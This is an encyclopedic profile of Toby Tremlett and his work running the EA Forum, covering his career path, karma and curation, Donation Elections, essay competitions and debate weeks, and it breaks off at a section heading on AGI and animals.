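# Toby Tremlett and the Effective Altruism Forum

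## Who is Toby Tremlett, and how did he come to work on the EA Forum?

Toby Tremlett is the Product Lead of the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a public website where people interested in effective altruism publish and discuss posts. He has worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the site, since November 2023. On his Forum profile, he describes his job as being "responsible for the EA Forum's success". Outside work, he co-hosts a podcast, *The World Can Be Better*, which he announced in June 2026 in *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes*, his page of short, informal Forum posts.

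Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. Its followers donate to charities they believe are unusually effective or choose careers based on how much good they expect to do, and they often debate which problems deserve the effort. Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded CEA in 2012 to support this community. CEA runs the Forum and the EA Global conferences, and publishes the monthly EA Newsletter.

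The Forum opened in 2014 with material from an older group blog. A second version followed in 2018, with new code and a dedicated team, according to the Forum's own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*.

Forum readers vote on posts and comments, and those votes determine each one's karma score. Users also have a karma total, based on other people's votes on what they have written. Posts with low karma soon drop off the front page, so few people find them. In July 2026, after more than 600 bot accounts had messaged users about an iPad scam, Tremlett announced that accounts would need 10 karma to send messages. In September 2022, the Forum added a separate vote for agreement, so readers can reward a comment as useful and still disagree with it. In practice, people confuse the two votes. When Tremlett first introduced himself on the site, a user complained to him that readers press "agree" on comments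 that make no claim, such as questions. He replied that the disagree button ideally shouldn't serve the same purpose as karma, but that he couldn't see much harm in the examples.

Tremlett's profile page, *Toby Tremlett*, showed 10,007 karma around the start of September 2026, up from 2,099 on an older version from his first years in the job. Most of his 2026 posts are announcements and discussion threads, so his karma reflects the visibility his job gives him at least as much as how readers rate his writing.

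### Warwick and a run of short jobs

Tremlett earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Warwick. He was also vice president of the student effective altruism society, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff page, *Toby Tremlett*. Nearly everything else about his route into the job comes from Tremlett himself, mainly from his July 2025 post, *Writing about my job*. The pandemic began midway through his degree, and he found himself surprisingly productive. He did very well in the degree and also ran a philosophy magazine and a podcast. He also felt a strong obligation to do good with his career.

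He has written little about where that feeling came from, or what first drew him to effective altruism. He created his Forum account in January 2020. In a footnote to the 2025 post, he explains that he left the story out partly because he thinks his readers already find it obvious that consequences matter and that more good is better. He offered to tell it if anyone asked in the comments, but no one did.

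He took his dissertation question, whether we should enfranchise future generations, from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. People who don't yet exist will live with the results of decisions made now but can't vote on them, so any scheme to enfranchise future people needs someone alive today to vote on their behalf.

A week after finishing his degree, Tremlett started his first job, as research assistant to Richard Fisher, who was writing *The Long View*, a book about long-term thinking. He thinks he got the job because of his dissertation topic and a recommendation from a friend who knew more people in effective altruism than he did. The printed book includes some passages he drafted, from a few paragraphs to a page long. He enjoyed the work but concluded that solitary research with little feedback didn't suit him in the long run.

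At about the same time, he applied to be a content specialist at CEA, which he considered a long shot. He thinks he was rejected at the application stage because his writing sample was an existentialist blog post from university. Aaron Gertler, who then ran the content side of the Forum, advised him to save good emails he had sent and use them as samples in future. Tremlett thought this was mad, because writing a decent email didn't seem worth boasting about, but he has changed his mind after receiving a lot more email. The vacancy was probably the one Lizka Vaintrob filled in March 2022, when she took over from Gertler, as she announced in *Hello from the new Content Specialist at CEA*.

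Tremlett then spent six weeks working with Peter McIntyre, whom he had met at an EA Global conference, on an early version of Non-trivial. It later became a fellowship, but McIntyre was then planning a website for teenagers. The two would agree on a plan in the morning, and Tremlett would write an article. He often tested it that afternoon on someone from the target audience, then edited it with McIntyre before the day ended. He was proudest of a thought experiment that got 16-year-olds to understand counterfactual impact, meaning the good that would not have happened without you. If you take a job that an equally able person would have taken, for example, your counterfactual impact in it may be small. This way of working was nearly the opposite of how he had worked on Fisher's book, and he found it tiring and very productive.

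He then spent part of a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area on an EA communications fellowship, where he tried journalism. He wrote an article for *Asterisk*, a quarterly journal, but the editors held it for a couple of months and then decided not to run it. With the podcast *Hear This Idea*, he helped run the Amplify Creative Grants programme, which funded podcasts and YouTube projects. He considers *How I Learned to Love Shrimp* its biggest success, though when a listener thanked him for the show, he credited its two hosts and said the programme had only chosen to fund them.

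The longest of these jobs, except perhaps the book, was about six months of work on a textbook for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Tremlett wrote its appendix on normative ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about what makes actions right or wrong, and a short section on AI and law. He contributed philosophy and clear prose to the project, which is the only job he lists from before CEA that was plainly about AI.

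### How CEA hired him

After finishing his parts of the textbook, Tremlett did freelance copy-editing and some tutoring, and applied for a lot of jobs, mostly ones that involved explaining EA research. He believes he reached the final interviews for a climate communications job at the charity Founders Pledge. He came second for a research communicator job at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. He liked how it ran the hiring round, especially that it told candidates how they ranked as they went along.

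The Forum team was advertising for staff by July 2023. Tremlett saw the advertisement but didn't apply at first. He admired CEA but had skimmed the description, and he suspects he fixed on some task that appealed to him less, maybe moderation. He applied only after another nudge, possibly from Vaintrob. Giving What We Can also recommended him to CEA, which he thinks probably helped somewhat.

CEA then gave him several work tests, including one that he did in person with Vaintrob over two days. He thinks he did well because he could reason in the way effective altruists value, showing each step and saying which uncertainties mattered and what might be done about them. His impression is that after the first couple of stages the tests counted for more than his experience. He saw the process only as a candidate, but this would fit with his never having held a long-term job of this kind.

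Tremlett warns readers not to underrate his network's role, and the details support him. A friend recommended him to Fisher. He met McIntyre at a conference, and McIntyre may have prompted him to apply for the fellowship. The organisation that had just turned him down vouched for him to the one that hired him. These connections didn't get him through the work tests, but someone equally able with fewer friends in the movement might never have taken them.

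Tremlett started in November 2023 and joked in his introductory post that he was doubling the capacity of "the team formerly known as Lizka". Lizka Vaintrob stayed on as Content Specialist and led the new team of two. Tremlett's title was Content Manager, and several commenters had assumed that he would manage Vaintrob.

### Why this and not philosophy

Academic philosophy was the alternative career Tremlett came closest to. He had been good at it at Warwick, and for a while he also wanted to do it in his spare time. Philosophers within effective altruism helped talk him out of it. Several told him, in varying words, not to go into philosophy if he could imagine doing anything else, and not to bother unless a top-ten department would accept him, or a top-fifteen one if they were being generous.

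He also doubts that philosophy is worth much. Tremlett writes in the 2025 post that most of it is "epiphenomenal", a term philosophers use for something that has causes but no effects. He seems to mean that philosophical conclusions, including theories of mind such as panpsychism, change little about the world or what people do. Ethics should be an exception, since it bears on the kind of action he cares about, but he is sceptical that it is an area of knowledge at all and suspects that its usual methods are not much better than "opinion-laundering". Presumably he means that philosophers use arguments to make moral opinions they already hold look like findings.

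A moral philosopher could reply that checking opinions against general principles sometimes forces people to give the opinions up, which laundering doesn't do. Effective altruism also counts against the view that philosophy changes nothing, since two philosophers founded CEA, where Tremlett now works. And his view that more good is better, which he treats as too obvious to need explaining, is a claim in ethics. Tremlett doesn't address these objections. He makes his case in one paragraph and says the ideas would do better as a disgruntled blog post than as a thesis, so it is best read as an explanation of a career choice. He also had a temperamental reason to avoid a philosophy doctorate, which involves a lot of working alone with little feedback. He had learnt while working on Fisher's book that he doesn't much enjoy that.

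The Forum appealed to him partly for personal reasons. In the introductory post, he calls it the first place he had found online where people responded to his writing and understood it, often better than he did. He also thought his comparative advantage was in grasping ideas quickly and explaining them, and he wanted to use it on ideas he considered important. The CEA job involved some writing and gave him considerable freedom to decide what was worth doing.

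In 2025, Tremlett's argument for the job's impact relied heavily on the Forum's potential for growth. He believed that the Forum and the newsletter could be much larger, since the world surely has more than a few thousand potential good Forum authors. He could also commit for a few years to a role that rewards building up knowledge of the area and getting to know the authors. And he could not imagine effective altruism being much of a community without at least the Forum and the EA Global conferences. But in autumn 2026, replying to a critical post, he agreed that the Forum had been "marginally too focused on 'growth'" and said the new aim was to make the site useful to people already deeply involved in the movement.

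### Three titles

Tremlett was Content Manager for about a year and a half. He worked alongside Vaintrob until roughly March 2024, and she announced her departure from CEA that October. In the Forum's *Open thread* (2025) for April to June, he still introduced himself as Content Manager. By 23 July he wrote that he had become Content Strategist "a few months ago", which puts the change in the spring of 2025. One copy of his profile has the old title in the header and the new one in the text below.

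Tremlett may have become Product Lead when the team's leadership changed, but the date is less clear. On 27 July, Sarah Cheng (2026) announced in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that she had left CEA for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She had been running the Online Team, which looks after CEA's websites, as well as the Forum and its moderation team. She handed the Forum and its moderators to Tremlett, and Rory Fenton temporarily took over the Online Team. Tremlett's profile listed him as Product Lead by about the end of August. CEA's staff page still lists him as Content Strategist, but it looks out of date.

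He was still Product Lead in autumn 2026, with more responsibility and fewer colleagues than in 2023. Cheng estimates that in 2025 CEA cut staff time on the Forum from about five full-time equivalents to about two. Tremlett wrote that by that autumn the team was down to himself and one developer.

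## What does he do to run the Forum?

Tremlett described the job in July 2025, when he was Content Strategist. Each week he put together the Forum Digest, an email of selected posts, and each month he wrote the EA Newsletter. He ran events, moderated the site with other moderators, and tried to be approachable to new authors. He was also responsible for the quality of what people read there, because "the buck has to stop somewhere", though he writes very little of it himself. As Product Lead, he now also takes feature requests and complaints.

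He spent up to a quarter of his time on routine publishing: the Newsletter, the Digest and curation (marking a post as especially worth reading). He spent much of the rest trying to hit targets, which he mostly set himself. The Online Team planned in six-week "octaves", each divided into one-week sprints. His goal for an octave might be a certain number of good posts that wouldn't have existed without him. That summer, what he called his real goal was for 8,587 different users to have logged in during 2025 by 19 August. To hit his targets, he emailed possible authors, advertised on social media, searched Substack for writers he wanted on the Forum, and roughly estimated what projects might be worth. He also spent more of his time than before finding new readers for the Newsletter.

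Someone who logs in once counts towards that target as much as someone who comments every day. Sofia Balderson, who runs a similar online space, commented on his post that the trust he builds with authors matters even more than such goals, though it is probably hard to track. She found writing on the Forum less intimidating after he took the job, and she posted more of her drafts because he was always willing to review them. Tremlett wanted to be better with numbers, and a conversation with his manager had made him realise that he sometimes chose varied work over the work that would do the most good.

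### How a post finds its readers

Karma does the first round of sorting, and Tremlett has said he is very likely to include a post in the Digest if it passes 50 karma. He also suspects that readers have a fixed idea of how much karma a post deserves. If a post reached 60 on its first day, later readers who thought 60 was about right wouldn't vote on it. Karma would then be a poor guide to how many people read a good post, though he hadn't checked the totals to see whether this happens.

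Niche posts are a bigger problem, because a careful piece that interests only a few specialists may get too little karma for them ever to see it. Tremlett can curate such a post, which he says "massively increases the attention that it gets" (*The Featured Page*, 2026). Early in 2026 he curated a post by an author he called Jan, explaining that Jan had shared his model in roughly enough detail for a reader to repeat the investigation (*All of Toby Tremlett's Comments + Replies*). He also called the post "pretty criminally underrated" and said that curation was partly meant to find more readers for posts like it. He usually picks something from the past few weeks, but around the same time he chose a 12-year-old post and asked whether the movement had used its resources well in the decade since.

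Tremlett also handles moderation and housekeeping. He greets new users by name and offers them feedback on drafts. When an argument gets heated, he reminds people of the rules, one of which is that users can be banned for downvoting someone's posts faster than they could read them. He has also published guidelines for new topic tags, which group posts by subject. Anyone proposing a tag must first find at least three posts by different authors that fit it.

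### Getting people to write

At the end of January 2025, Tremlett gave a talk on Forum writing to research fellows at Apart, an AI safety organisation, and a few days later he posted part of the handout. He asks writers to be engaging, honest and clear. They should open with a short summary, use headings that state what each section argues, and give concrete examples. They should also admit uncertainty and set out their reasoning so that readers can see where they disagree. "Don't aim to persuade, aim to explain", he writes. Most Forum readers know the basic arguments about AI risk, but a writer about to use an acronym is probably discussing something niche and should explain it. He also tells writers not to answer every possible objection in advance, since they can deal with the rest in the comments.

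That last piece of advice is close to the idea behind Draft Amnesty Week, when users publish drafts they would otherwise leave unfinished. Vaintrob had run a one-day version in 2022. Tremlett's first full week, in March 2024, drew posts from 42 authors, and 10 of the posts passed 50 karma. The EA Forum's tag page, *Draft Amnesty Week (2024)*, lists an essay on fetal suffering in late-term abortions at 230 karma and a short post asking whether effective altruism is different at minus two. Tremlett contributed an essay on the ethics of reintroducing predators. He had spent months on it but says he wouldn't have posted it without the nudge.

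The event in early 2025 did better. It produced 52 posts, 14 of them with at least 50 karma, according to *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week*, his announcement of another one that October. It was also much less work to organise, because most of the effort goes into talking to people about their drafts, and he found that most of the posts had needed no particular prompting from him. Drafts took up 13.2% of the time people spent on the Forum that week, up from 10.8% during the 2024 event. He didn't see the increase as clearly good, because drafts ought to be worse on average than finished posts and he wouldn't want them to crowd those out.

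The event has since become a regular part of the Forum. After Tremlett (2026) announced the next one in *Draft Amnesty*, a user asked whether a post resembling ChatGPT-written LinkedIn slop would be tolerated. He replied that readers would still downvote it, but that he would be slower than usual to take a weak post off the front page.

### The Donation Elections

The Forum's largest regular event is Giving Season, in November and December, which has included a Donation Election since 2023. Users donate to a shared fund and vote on which charities should receive it, though they can vote without donating. Voters divided points among the candidates in 2023 and have ranked them since 2024. Each ballot first counts towards its top choice. The charity in last place is then eliminated, and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. This repeats until three charities remain, and they split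 the fund in proportion to their final votes.

| Year | Voters | Fund | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 341 | $34,856 | Rethink Priorities; Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund; EA Animal Welfare Fund |
| 2024 | 485 | about $15,000 | Rethink Priorities; EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project |
| 2025 | 314 | about $15,200 | EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project; Against Malaria Foundation |

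The 2023 total includes $5,000 from CEA. *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) and *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025) give the later turnouts. In 2025 only 44 people donated, including Tremlett, who gave $1,000. The fund barely reached the level at which he had promised users a debate week on a topic of their choice.

A reader who commented on *2024 Donation Election Results* objected to the counting method because looking only at first choices in each round can eliminate a charity that most voters like but few rank first. When the reader counted every preference, the same three charities won in a different order, so the method affected only how they shared the money.

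Tremlett's main concern was that charities would win the Forum's Donation Election by having more supporters. When some charities asked in November 2024 how far they could promote the election, he said they could tell their supporters about it and mention that they were candidates, but couldn't ask for votes. He wanted the result to show what Forum users thought an extra donation to each charity would achieve. He admitted that asking charities to follow this rule wouldn't be enough, so the team also checked voting patterns and excluded accounts created after it announced the election. The organisers acknowledged in *Donation Election 2025* (2025) that tactical voting is harder to rule out, because a live leaderboard shows people which votes would change the result.

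The election looks poor as a fundraiser. CEA put the cost of the whole 2023 season at $30,000 to $35,000, mostly in staff time, and Tremlett expected 2024 to have cost about the same or slightly less, which would be roughly twice what the 2024 fund paid out. But he has never treated fundraising as the main purpose. He cares more about the discussion, and one rule change seems to have helped it a lot. From 2024, a charity could stand only if it first explained on the Forum what it would do with more money, and the number of organisations writing full posts about this rose from 19 to 46. The EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* page includes a version of the same requirement.

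Those posts also bring in donations directly. Cheng first estimated that the 2024 season had raised $74,000 to $85,000 for the candidates outside the fund, but figures were missing for some of the most popular ones. The following autumn, the *Giving Season 2025 announcement* (2025) gave an estimate of $130,000 to $150,000 for organisations that had posted. Some of those donors would presumably have given to a similar charity anyway. After the 2023 election, 32% of voters said the season had changed their donation priorities, but only 16 people said the change was more than slight.

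### Two essay competitions

In autumn 2025 Tremlett ran a competition for essays responding to *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection about the view that improving the long-term future is a central moral priority. The top prize was $1,000. Some early entrants had apparently taken the title as an invitation to write about longtermism in general, so in September Tremlett added a rule that entries must show "deep engagement with the book, or one particular chapter". He read the entries first and sent only plausible winners to the judges. After the deadline on 20 October he delayed the announcement of the winners by about a week. He told readers that the judges weren't to blame, and that he had a CEA retreat and wanted time to write a proper post about the winners.

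Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was one of the people who asked Tremlett what counted as deep engagement. The next year's competition was about DiGiovanni's work. In April 2026 Tremlett wrote confidently that we can make the future go better either by avoiding near-term catastrophes or by improving the futures in which we survive. DiGiovanni argues that we may have no good reason to think any particular action does either. Tremlett responded in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, published on 19 June.

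DiGiovanni argues that an impartial altruist should prefer one action to another only if its expected value is higher, meaning roughly that its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, are better overall. DiGiovanni adds that we shouldn't invent a precise figure or force a best guess when we understand the consequences too poorly to justify one, and that we understand them that poorly when we try to count all of them, out to the far future. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. A commenter on the announcement replied that picking a number may feel arbitrary, but that this is no reason not to do it. DiGiovanni answered that choosing one number over others for no reason is what needs defending.

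Entrants could attack one premise, deny that the conclusion followed, or accept it and say what an altruist should do anyway. Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds research on such questions, offered $5,000 for essays, $2,000 for comments and up to $50,000 for a breakthrough. DiGiovanni judged the essays with the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic. The judges knew the subject well enough to understand the entries, but one drawback was that one of them had written the argument under discussion.

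The organisers received 76 essays. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) named Elliott Thornley the winner, with Magnus Vinding and a writer called Impartial Partially joint second. Thornley accepted that we should think about the far future with a set of probability estimates instead of one. He pointed out that some actions aren't the best on any estimate in the set. For each of these, under standard assumptions, some way of choosing at random among actions does better on every estimate, so we have a reason to prefer something else. Vinding objected to requiring all the estimates to agree, since a single conflicting estimate can turn a clear verdict into no verdict. He proposed degrees of preference instead. Impartial Partially suggested asking how an action affects each person, then setting aside the people for whom we can't tell.

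The judges liked these essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they kept the large prize open. One judge's main doubt about Thornley's approach was that an action could be best on one estimate and terrible on another. Vinding had entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. Will Aldred, a Forum moderator who works at Macroscopic, admitted in *Results* that this had "totally escaped" him when he designed the competition. For *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Tremlett opened a discussion thread and helped judge the comments. Users wrote more than 150 comments across the week's posts. He also planned to keep the entries off the Forum's new featured page, so that anyone tired of cluelessness could read about other topics there.

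### The featured page

Tremlett launched that page on 28 July 2026 as an experiment. It is a second homepage for posts that he thinks could change how people try to do good. The old front page is still available as "New & Upvoted", and logged-in users return to whichever page they last chose. He expected moderators to add about six posts a week. Nearly every post above 100 karma is also added automatically, which he expected to contribute another two. During the trial he made the moderators' choices himself.

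Tremlett argued that the Forum does many useful things, but that "not all good things are equally good". He thinks the most valuable conversations are those that could move money or talent from one problem to another. He wanted to reward people for writing such posts, and to give busy decision-makers a reason to keep reading. He also expected many more weak posts as the movement grew and more people published AI-generated text. Picking out the best posts takes less work than removing the rest. A featured post has to be engaging, clear and honest, qualities he also recommends in his writing advice, and it has to contain something that could change an impartial altruist's priorities.

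Nick Laing, a frequent commenter, tested this by listing five posts he admired. Tremlett said he would feature three. He would probably leave out a motivational essay called "Aim high, even if you fall short", because he wanted to encourage work on choosing between causes and thought people would find the essay anyway. He didn't see how "Effective altruism is a question (not an ideology)" would affect anyone's use of resources, though its karma would get it onto the page regardless.

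The criteria also exclude most posts about the community, which he thinks already get plenty of karma and comments. He guessed that this would exclude many criticisms of CEA and the Forum, unless they might lead someone to fund or build an alternative. The 100-karma rule wouldn't help those posts, because it doesn't apply to anything tagged "community". So a CEA employee decides which criticisms of CEA get the extra attention. Tremlett raised this issue himself in a footnote and asked readers to call him out if he had it wrong.

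Other complaints were easier to fix. A user disliked the large pictures, so Tremlett used Claude to write a plain list view that afternoon, and Ollie Etherington, the developer who had built the page, put it live within hours. On 21 August, Tremlett announced that the page would stay and asked for ideas for a second version, which might involve a complete redesign.

Three days later Abraham Rowe wrote that he was using the Forum less because of the change. He could no longer tell where people were talking, and had just found a relevant post that he had missed a week earlier. Tremlett replied that "New & Upvoted" was the old front page, so Rowe could ignore the other one and nothing should change for him. He added that he had featured the post Rowe missed, and that it would probably have dropped out of view quickly under the old system.

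Tremlett had a good point about that post, but the first part of his reply is less convincing. A front page sorted by votes depends on other people reading and voting there. If enough of them switch to the featured page, the old one will change even for someone who never leaves it. Laing warned of part of this in July, saying that it might be harder for posts to reach 100 karma once they no longer appeared on the front page by default.

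## How do his debate weeks work, and what have they achieved?

In a debate week, the Forum's users vote on a single statement and spend seven days arguing about it. Tremlett has run four since July 2024, two of them about AI. The Forum had already held a debate on pausing AI development in 2023, before he joined CEA. When he began planning his own, he said he would seek out authors, as the 2023 debate had.

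### How a week runs

The statement sits in a banner at the top of the front page, above a line that runs from disagree to agree. Logged-in users drag their profile picture to any point on this debate slider and can move it as often as they like until the week ends. Other people's votes stay hidden until a user clicks to reveal them, so anyone worried about bias can vote first. Votes are public, although the team had used an anonymous slider for an earlier event. According to a reply under *DIY debate week*, the team thought people would take their votes more seriously with their names attached, and would want to know where people they recognised stood.

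After voting, users can add a comment explaining their vote. Since October 2024, these comments have also appeared in a discussion thread, where others can reply, and since March 2025 the thread has shown each commenter's first and latest vote. Tremlett also asks people who know the subject to write posts, though anyone can write one. Posts don't have to take a side, and he is happy with a book review or a list of cruxes (beliefs that would change a person's overall view if they changed). Two of the weeks included a symposium, a two-hour slot in which invited guests answered comments in writing.

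### AI welfare, July 2024

The first debate week ran from 1 to 7 July 2024, on the statement "AI welfare should be an EA priority". AI welfare is the wellbeing of AI systems, if they can have any, including pleasure, pain or frustration. When Tremlett announced the week, he argued that if digital minds matter as much as people and are far easier to create, most of the minds that matter in future may be digital. He added that there might be only a few decades to influence how people treat them. A footnote defined "priority" as 5% of effective altruism's unrestricted talent and 5% of its unrestricted funding.

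In the week's *Discussion Thread* (2024), the user trammell argued that the main danger is a missed opportunity, because people could build a comfortable future for themselves that has only a tiny fraction of the value that huge numbers of happy artificial minds would have added. Ben Millwood preferred to wait because we will understand AI better later and can probably fix most of our mistakes about its welfare then, whereas extinction can't be undone. Nathan Young replied that experts take years to train and the public argument might start before they were ready. Millwood saw no reason to think there would be only one public argument. Tremlett had asked people not to spend too much of the week on whether AI could ever be sentient, but by Friday Young and another user were discussing whether a graphics processor could be conscious.

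Tremlett reports in *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (2024) that the event beat both targets he had set. He wanted 50 participants, counting anyone who voted, commented or posted, and over 558 people voted. He also wanted the equivalent of 25 people moving their vote by a quarter of the slider, and 53 people moved at least that far. The week produced 28 posts, 7 of them with 50 karma or more. Users spent 127 hours on debate posts, 11.6% of all the time they spent on the Forum that week.

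The first result is less impressive than it looks, because dragging a picture along a line counts as much as writing an essay. He had also never run the format before, so 50 can't have been much more than a guess. The second is closer to what he cared about. Roughly one voter in ten moved a long way, which seems like a lot for a week of online argument. Arguments may have persuaded some of them, but others may only have noticed the footnote about 5%. The count also leaves out anyone who read the posts first and voted once, and it ends with the week, so it can't show whether anyone's new opinion lasted or affected their donations.

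Tremlett had tried to measure what was changing people's minds. When users moved their vote, the site prompted them to name the posts that had influenced them, and gave each post points based on how far the vote had moved. Only 30 users named any. The second most influential post by this measure was Tremlett's own announcement, which he thought shouldn't have ranked at all. He suggested either dropping the feature or counting every change of mind equally.

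Total time on the site didn't clearly rise, and the daily average was higher the week after. The comparison with the weeks before is messy because a controversy about the Manifest conference drew many comments in June. New users arrived at a very slightly higher rate than in any other week that summer, and private messaging didn't increase. So most of the 127 hours probably replaced time the same people would have spent reading something else on the Forum. That could still be worthwhile if AI welfare deserved more of their attention than it was getting.

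The posts are better evidence that the event produced something new. Six of the seven that reached 50 karma were by authors Tremlett had spoken to or messaged about the event, though some of these authors would presumably have written about AI welfare eventually anyway. The most popular post listed in the EA Forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week (2024)* is a set of research questions about digital minds by Andreas Mogensen, who later judged the cluelessness competition. The one successful post Tremlett hadn't solicited was by a user called JWS, who argued that nobody had yet given the justifications needed to make AI welfare a priority.

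The debate weeks had a few effects elsewhere. An organisation asked for the votes in a more readable form to help with its fundraising, and the forecasting site Metaculus adopted the idea for its own "focus week". A rationality meetup of about half a dozen people discussed the topic. Its organiser, jenn, described an imaginary AI that might be developing sentience, and almost everyone said they should shoot the mainframe immediately. The group then tried and failed to think of a way an AI could show that it deserved moral consideration without also showing that it was dangerous.

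### The trouble with 5%

Tremlett knew the wording would be difficult. In May he had asked users for help with it and called "Digital minds should be a top 5 EA cause area" uncomfortably vague. The statement he chose was similarly vague, and most of the complaints were about the footnote meant to clarify it.

The user finm asked what period the 5% covered. A comment on the announcement pointed out that if it meant the next year, the movement would have to find ways to spend about $10 million on AI welfare by the end of 2025. Someone could think the field badly needed more money and still consider that impractical. Tremlett admitted that he had overlooked this and said he might have specified a year or a decade. Another user, Jason, found "unrestricted" unclear. Tremlett explained that he meant money that donors allocate by roughly impartial reasoning about consequences, not, for example,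 a foundation's aid budget that happens to reach a charity effective altruists like. Nick Laing thought 5% was too high a bar for something merely called a priority. Tremlett agreed that this was a good point and suggested that he could have asked whether AI welfare should be *more* of a priority, with strong agreement meaning three times the current resources.

A user called Leo found a problem with the slider. Someone who wanted to spend 3% on AI welfare, and was firmly against 5%, ought to vote at the far left, next to people who wanted to spend nothing. Tremlett said he would treat a half-agree as some figure below 5%. Leo, who would have preferred a scale from 0% to 100% of funding, replied that others would read a half-agree as partial support for 5%.

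About 340 people had voted by 3 July, so Tremlett didn't change the statement and instead asked voters to explain their interpretations in the thread. That was fair to the early voters, but the final distribution doesn't show how much money Forum users wanted to spend. In the retrospective he concluded that the next statement should be either unambiguous and empirical or clear and about values, and that he should get feedback before finalizing it. He also wanted a less niche topic and a better display, since the banner had become too crowded to read.

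### Two debates about priorities

He made most of these changes for the second debate week, from 7 to 13 October 2024. Users voted on whether an extra $100 million would do more good spent on animal welfare than on global health. In *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*, Tremlett (2024) explained that he had picked an exact sum to avoid the earlier vagueness, and a large one so that people would consider ambitious projects. By comparison, donors were giving an estimated $91 million a year to farmed animal advocacy in the United States. To address finm's question about time, he told voters to imagine a new trust that could spend the money at any time. The banner now showed the votes as a histogram.

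This time 564 people voted, hardly more than in July, and they favoured animal welfare, with an average of 0.70 on a scale from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree). The discussion was much bigger. The EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* (2024) lists 16 posts by other users with at least 50 karma, more than twice as many as in July, and the discussion thread reached 380 comments, compared with 24. Part of that increase came from the new feature, since 146 voters attached comments that went straight into the thread, but there were more than 200 other comments.

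The voters chose themselves, so the vote isn't strong evidence that most people in effective altruism think animal welfare is undervalued relative to global development, as one EA Forum user claimed. In *weeatquince's quick takes*, a user suggested that people who work on animals had more reason to post that week, because their field feels much shorter of money. Voting in public may also add bias. One voter felt slightly uncomfortable on the animal side of the slider because they thought of themselves as a global health person, though they knew this shouldn't affect their judgement. Another found the event divisive, and had spent much of their baby's first birthday arguing with strangers about animals and humans. Tremlett enjoyed the week but later said it had come fairly close to having too much agreement, which probably meant fewer people changed their minds.

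The third debate, from 17 to 23 March 2025, was more abstract. Its question was whether, at the margin, work to prevent human extinction is better than work to improve the futures in which we survive. It was also the first debate with a symposium, which Tremlett (2025) described beforehand in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. CEA's co-founder William MacAskill and four other guests, including Mogensen, took questions in writing. New labels in *Discussion Thread* (2025) showed which commenters had changed their minds.

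The most serious criticism was about the topic. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva, who had liked several earlier debates, called this one strange and possibly counterproductive. jackva argued that few real projects clearly do one of these things and not the other, so settling the question would change little, and that a public discussion of trading extinction off against other losses would make the movement look out of touch to nearly everyone else trying to do good. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* noticed that people kept asking what they could do to make the future better, which supports the first point. The wording also caused trouble again. One voter's answer depended on how to count an AI takeover that leaves most people alive.

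A month later the Forum let all its users put slider polls in their own posts. Tremlett has encouraged people to use them ever since, partly because he doesn't have time to run every debate he would like to see.

### The vote CEA overruled

Users were supposed to choose the topic of the fourth debate, as a reward for the money they had raised in the 2025 Donation Election. In *Propose a debate topic* (2026), Tremlett asked for suggestions and introduced himself as "the foremost global expert in EA Forum debate weeks", because he had run three. He advised people to choose a topic on which the average reader has no knee-jerk opinion, and to write a statement that would split the Forum. He added that the person proposing a topic should ideally think it important but have no strong view on it, because it is very hard not to frame a debate in a leading way.

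In late January, he put ten suggestions to a karma vote in *Vote on our next debate week* (2026). The winner, with 59 karma, was the claim that countering democratic backsliding is now more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns. The runner-up, with 36, was the claim that policy approaches to AI safety currently do more good than technical alignment work. Third place, with 28, went to the claim that a world where AI goes well for humans will by default go well for other sentient beings. Tremlett had submitted that one himself, based on a comment by Kevin Xia.

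Voters had been warned in a footnote that CEA might veto a topic for legal or practical reasons, though Tremlett thought this very unlikely. They were also told, in a note under the first option, that the Forum's policy on politics would restrict the discussion. When voting closed on 2 February, he announced that he couldn't name a winner until he had checked the topics against that policy. He apologised for not checking first, and reminded people that Substack and Twitter have no such rule.

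Laing was surprised, and said it didn't seem very "EA" to censor topics because they might be difficult. The policy allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances, and he suggested that the team could end the debate if it turned nasty. Aaron Gertler, who had led the policy's development, also wanted an exception, at least as a test. He argued that when the leaders of the country that is the biggest aid donor and AI power want to slash aid and speed up AI without regard for safety, politics is already a concern of effective altruism. Tremlett thanked them and promised an update that month.

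*Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, posted on 2 March 2026, reported that CEA had vetoed the top two topics, so the third would go ahead. Tremlett wrote that he probably couldn't answer questions about the reasons. He added that he and Sarah Cheng, who then ran the Forum, thought it was important for the movement to have these conversations, and that CEA might be able to run one of the two debates later in the year. Andrew Roxby quoted the policy's promise that the Forum would not prohibit content "because of its political nature", and said that vetoing the community's top choices without explanation could erode its discussion norms and good faith. Tremlett didn't reply to him in the thread.

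Roxby had a strong case, particularly about the second topic. The politics policy suggests why CEA might avoid a debate on democratic backsliding, but it is harder to see why it ruled out comparing two kinds of AI safety work, which Forum users discuss all the time. The outcome was also awkward for Tremlett, because his employer's vetoes left his own entry as the winner. But he had credited Xia from the start, and he followed the order of the vote.

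### AGI and animals

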